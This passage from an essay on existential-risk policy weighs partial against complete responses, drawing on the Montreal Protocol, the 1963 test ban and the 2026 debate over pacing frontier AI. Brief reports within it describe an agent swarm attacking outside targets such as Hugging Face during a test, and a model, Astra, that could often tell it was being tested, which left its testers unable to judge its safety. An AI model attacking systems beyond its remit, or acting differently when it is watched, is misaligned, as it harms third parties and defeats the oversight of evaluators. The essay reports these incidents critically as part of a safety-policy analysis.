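Martin and Pindyck also tried their method on rough estimates for seven catastrophes: a major virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With moderate risk aversion, the method favours averting all except climate change and earthquakes. With stronger risk aversion, it favours averting climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though averting any one of those three would be worth more than its cost if judged alone. Their later paper *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*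 (2019) also counts deaths, and estimates that avoiding major pandemics would be worth at least 10 per cent of annual consumption.

Background risk therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In Martin and Pindyck's example, a second catastrophe raises what society would pay to avert the first from 33 to 40 per cent. In Thorstad's work, other threats reduce the value of removing a given number of percentage points of risk. The effects differ because the catastrophes in *Averting Catastrophes* leave people alive but poorer, and so in greater need of what remains. Extinction leaves nobody with such needs, so another deadly threat only shortens the future that a response could save.

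Responses to extinction risks can therefore reinforce one another, as in the earlier example with risks of 90 and 10 per cent. Permanently halving a risk of 20 per cent per century adds 5v, and halving it again, to 5 per cent, adds another 10v. The rising cost of paying for several programmes works against this, but that cost matters only if the programmes are expensive. Ten programmes that each cost a third of the world's remaining consumption would leave less than 2 per cent of it, while ten that each cost 0.1 per cent would leave 99 per cent.

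## Choosing between a partial step and a complete response

A government offered a partial measure may hope for something better, such as a treaty that every country joins or a ban instead of a quota. The better response might never come, and accepting the partial measure could make it more or less likely. The government then has to weigh a small reduction in risk now against a large one it might get later.

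### A worked example

Suppose a complete response to a threat would remove 90 per cent of the risk, and there is a 30 per cent chance that governments will adopt it. If they only wait for it, the expected reduction is 0.3 × 90, or 27 per cent of the risk. In the meantime, they could also take a partial step that is certain to remove 20 per cent of the risk. The complete response would replace it if they adopted that response later.

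Waiting looks better at first, since 27 is more than 20. But governments that take the step can still adopt the complete response afterwards. If q is the chance that they do, the expected reduction is

q × 90% + (1 − q) × 20% = 20% + q × 70%

If q is still 30 per cent, this comes to 41 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, it falls to 27 per cent, the same as waiting. The step is therefore better than waiting unless it cuts the chance of the complete response from 30 per cent to below 10 per cent.

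For other numbers, let p be the chance of the complete response if governments wait, C the share of the risk it would remove, and s the share the step removes. The step is better if

q > (p × C − s) / (C − s)

| Chance of the complete response if governments wait | Risk it would remove | Risk the step removes | The step is better if the chance stays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 10% |
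| 30% | 90% | 5% | 26% |
| 30% | 90% | 1% | 29% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 36% |
| 80% | 90% | 20% | 74% |
| 20% | 90% | 20% | Better even at zero |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | Better even at zero |

A weak step is worth taking only if it does little political damage. If it removes only 1 per cent of the risk, as partial coverage of a weakest-link problem might, it must lower the chance of the complete response by less than a percentage point. Even a stronger step adds little when the complete response is likely, because governments will probably replace it. If the complete response has an 80 per cent chance, the step adds only 4 percentage points to the expected reduction in risk, and lowering that chance by about 6 points would cancel the gain.

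Timing usually strengthens the case for the step. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over 50 years, the step can begin now, and the complete response cannot begin for ten years. Waiting for the complete response then removes only 21.6 per cent of the risk, because a fifth of the danger has passed before it starts. The step is better as long as q stays above about 3 per cent. But if the step has only an even chance of adoption, and attempting it does the same political damage whether or not it is adopted, q has to stay above 21 per cent in the original example for the step to be better.

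Nobody can measure p or q in advance. The experiments on carbon taxes and green-energy nudges are some evidence that a small measure can weaken support for a large one, though they measured only opinions. An agreement can also make a stronger one more likely, for instance by paying for inspectors and getting countries used to sharing data. If the partial step raised the chance of the complete response from 30 to 50 per cent, the expected reduction would be 55 per cent, twice the expected reduction from waiting.

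### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-measured case of a partial agreement that countries later extended. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their production and use of five CFCs by about 1999 and to freeze three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply. Negotiators left out several other chemicals that damage ozone, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, the pesticide methyl bromide, and the HCFCs, a less damaging group that industry was starting to use in place of CFCs.

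Halving CFC emissions would not have halved the damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades or even a century and chlorine would have kept building up, though more slowly. In a 1996 paper in *Nature*, Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated the effect on skin cancer. The table shows their results alongside the chlorine projections in the assessments of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

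| Agreement | Main duties of rich countries | Projected chlorine | Projected skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Rises steeply | Up to four times as common by 2100 |
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs; freeze halons | Still rises, but a decade or more later | Up to twice as common by 2100 |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, and methyl chloroform by 2005 | No long-term fall yet | – |
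| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and the rest by 1996; begin to control HCFCs and methyl bromide | Falls in the long term | Peaks almost 10% higher around 2060 |

At the upper end of these estimates, the 1987 text would have limited the increase in skin cancer in 2100 to 100 per cent instead of 300, preventing about two-thirds of the extra cases. But the number of cases would still have been climbing. The Copenhagen changes made the increase temporary instead of permanent. In their 2022 assessment, WMO and UNEP projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

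The original text made the controls fairly easy to strengthen. It required countries to review them at least every four years, starting in 1990, and allowed a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without a new round of ratification. In London, countries also set up a fund to help poorer members pay for substitutes, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards.

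Holding out for a full ban in 1987 might have produced no treaty, because the European Community resisted the much deeper cuts that the United States had proposed. The treaty, a partial step, almost certainly raised the chance of the complete response, a full ban. It is less clear how much it raised that chance, because scientists established the link between CFCs and the Antarctic ozone hole at about the time of the signing, and that discovery might have led to a ban even without the treaty.

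Ozone may also be an unusually easy case. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. Scientists could measure the chemicals in the air, and the harm grew slowly enough to leave time for corrections. A country that kept using CFCs for a few years added to the damage but couldn't ruin the effort by itself.

In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 without controls. That would have been terrible for health and farming, but ozone loss was never shown to threaten extinction. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that a partial agreement can grow into a nearly complete one, but we can't infer from it how often that happens when a single lapse could be fatal.

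### A partial treaty that stalled

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had tried to ban underground tests as well but could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered at most three. In the treaty's preamble, the three countries stated that their eventual aim was to end all tests.

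Radioactive fallout, the public's main worry, dropped, but testing continued underground. The United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests after signing the 1963 treaty. Countries did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The partial ban probably took away much of the pressure for a complete one by removing the visible harm. After 1987, by contrast, the harm stayed visible because the ozone hole kept appearing every spring. It is harder to say whether the partial ban was a mistake, since talks on a full ban had already failed, so p may have been low to begin with, and the partial ban did reduce fallout. The two treaties suggest asking, before accepting a partial step, whether the remaining danger will be as easy to see as the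 danger the step removes.

### Buying time

A partial step that only postpones a danger can still reduce the total risk if people use the time to prepare. Bostrom has argued since 2002 for what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that protect against it. The order in which these technologies arrive matters more than when each one arrives.

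In his paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom says that a vulnerability opens when people discover a dangerous technology. It closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or people lose the ability to use the technology. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2035 and a full defence against it in 2045, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between them. The table compares several delays and, where the defence never comes, counts the risk up to 2135.

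| What happens | Years of exposure | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 18% |
| The dangerous technology comes five years later | 5 | 10% |
| Both technologies come five years later | 10 | 18% |
| No delay, and no defence is ever found | 100 | 87% |
| The dangerous technology comes five years later, and no defence is ever found | 95 | 85% |

A five-year delay nearly halves the risk if the defence stays on schedule. It achieves nothing if it also delays the defence by five years, and very little if no defence is coming. Bostrom's point about permanent vulnerability is therefore a reason not to treat delay as a solution.

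In *The Precipice*, Ord defines "existential security" as a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. To reach it, humanity would first have to get through the present dangers, and then build safeguards and institutions that keep future ones in check. A delay has lasting value if it makes existential security more likely. Otherwise it gives people extra years, which they would value, but leaves the long-run danger unchanged.

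#### Delay and the other risks

Delaying one technology also prolongs humanity's exposure to other risks. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) examines this tradeoff for superintelligent AI, meaning a system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. He separates risks that accumulate while humanity remains vulnerable, such as asteroid impacts, from risks that come with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delay can lower the risk from that event by giving researchers longer to work on AI alignment. But it also gives the other risks more time to accumulate, when a well-behaved superintelligence might have removed them.

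McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Each year of delay adds only about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, far less than the research removes. Human-made risks are a more serious objection to delay. Ord estimates the risk over a century at one in six for all threats and one in ten for AI, which leaves about 7 per cent for everything else, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

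On these numbers, a year's delay removes more than ten times as much risk as it adds. Both estimates are guesses, and a delay could increase risk overall if alignment research were nearly useless or if other technologies were much more dangerous than Ord thinks. McAleese also mentions a "hardware overhang", in which computer chips would keep improving during a delay, so AI could advance abruptly once it ended.

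### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed that July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress deliberately.

The signatories asked for the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Tools of this kind do not reduce risk by themselves, but they could make a stronger response possible. If they raised the chance of the complete response in the worked example from 30 to 35 per cent, the expected reduction in risk would rise from 27 to 31.5 per cent. One signatory commented that the effort would work only if it were international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

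Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that companies must improve their models more slowly, though they need not stop training them. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which has drastically sped up progress. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

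His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for its rivals. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the problems of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a later pause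 would be more useful than an earlier one, as long as it didn't come too late.

This argument is somewhat persuasive because safety researchers can now study deception and hacking in real systems. But Amodei runs a company that sells those systems, and his claim that a year or two would be enough is a judgement about unfinished research.

In the first essay, Amodei lists several levels of international cooperation, according to *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. They range from a ban on clearly dangerous uses, through shared testing and a limit on the speed of self-improvement, to a broad slowdown or pause. He considers this last level unlikely in the near future because it would be hard to verify and some country might cheat.

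#### Why companies do not slow down alone

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, even though all would gain if everyone cooperated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face attack that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

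*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a voluntary pause by OpenAI, which stopped its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and said they could not establish whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, the company's rules have allowed it to relax some safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

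This is a reason to want rules that bind every company, but it doesn't make voluntary steps useless. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the non-profit AI Futures Project, argues that the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. It recommends starting with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, because that is the simplest measure, and moving later to arrangements that would work better but are harder to run.

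#### How much time would the first steps buy?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei gave figures for some of his proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for US legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, which it may extend, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

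The next day, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), which estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones in the project's model. His estimates for the waiting periods assume that a company applies them throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
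|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All of these estimates are medians of wide distributions from a model of events that have never happened, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

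Four weeks is still far short of the aim of a year or two, which is 13 to 26 times as long. If a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guessed, four weeks would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. Present-day research may well achieve more per week than that, but it would have to achieve far more for a four-week delay to be a substantial response.

The short delays may bring other benefits. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the postponement to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Lifland considers the 14-day wait useful practice for longer ones. In the worked example's terms, the wait's direct effect is tiny, so its value depends mainly on whether it leads to a stronger rule or helps companies resist one.

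The same question applies to the evaluators. Anthropic agreed in October to independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Any later agreement will depend on outsiders' ability to check it, so weak access would also make the stronger steps less likely.

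#### Those who think only a halt is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that only an enforced international halt would suffice. In their view, nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system goals that are safe for humans, and present methods are nowhere near good enough. They argue that the first failure would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. Restraint by one company or country would only change who builds the fatal system.

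They want governments to put powerful computer chips under international monitoring and to prevent anyone from secretly assembling even a small cluster of them. Countries would have to be willing to enforce this by destroying a rogue data centre if necessary.

On these premises, partial restraint removes almost none of the risk, and it would not be worth taking if it made a halt even slightly less likely. But this conclusion depends on how hard alignment is. If a few more years of work would greatly improve the odds, as Amodei believes, a slowdown that provided those years would remove much of the risk, even with every company still in business. A halt, too, would only delay the danger unless governments could enforce it forever or researchers used the time to find a safe method.

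The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues for a complete response by using the analogy of a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If the driver can't see the edge, slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough, and the car has to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after the November essay, Häggström (2026) says he should have used 85 instead of 50.

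Slowing AI development can help if developers are able to recognize danger in time to stop, or if they are getting better at recognizing it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes safety as depending on three things: progress in making systems safe, the ability to judge how dangerous they are, and the ability to restrain their development. Slowing down helps most when the first two improve in the meantime. The case for stopping becomes stronger if tests can no longer show whether a model is safe, as Astra's testers reported.

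Lifland takes a position between the two camps. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

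#### Those who reject a slowdown

President Trump objects that China would catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". China's government has also dismissed the calls, describing them as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, which probably did not help him persuade Beijing.

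Amodei shares part of Trump's worry. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, it will bring great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and protect American models from theft.

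The fear of losing the lead is a stronger objection to a long slowdown than to a short one. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can spend six months on safety and still be in front. Export controls that lengthened the lead would give them more time. A slowdown of many years would need China's agreement, and Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and limits on both sides. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a new US–Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller step than a limit on development, and in early December 2026 neither government supported such a limit.

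#### Could demanding a halt backfire?

The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign for companies and countries to stop immediately, whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz summarises and disputes his argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause is the best outcome but an unlikely one. He argues that if it doesn't happen, survival may depend on having safety-minded people and companies at the frontier, and the campaign would have driven them out.

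The calculation at the start of this section can also cover his worry. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a global halt that removes 90 per cent of the risk from AI, and that careful companies would remove 30 per cent if no halt came. The expected reduction is 36 per cent. Then suppose a campaign for an immediate halt raises the chance of one to 15 per cent, but weakens the careful companies so much that they would remove only 20 per cent. The expected reduction falls to 30.5 per cent.

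If careful companies could remove only 2 per cent at first, and the campaign cut this to 1 per cent, the expected reduction would rise from about 11 to about 14 per cent. So Alexander's conclusion follows if careful companies can do a fair amount of good without a halt. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that these companies can do almost no good without a halt has little to lose by demanding one. Mowshowitz also disputes how much damage the campaign would do, and thinks that people who resign from AI companies and explain why can be very effective.

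Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offers a way to limit the loss. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposes that one leading company stop its research on new capabilities and move the staff to alignment and products. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and resume training if others did not follow. It would give up some of its lead but keep together the people on whom Alexander's fallback relies. The hard part would be deciding later, from ambiguous evidence, whether rivals were really pausing, and Irving doubts that companies are good at acting on such evidence.
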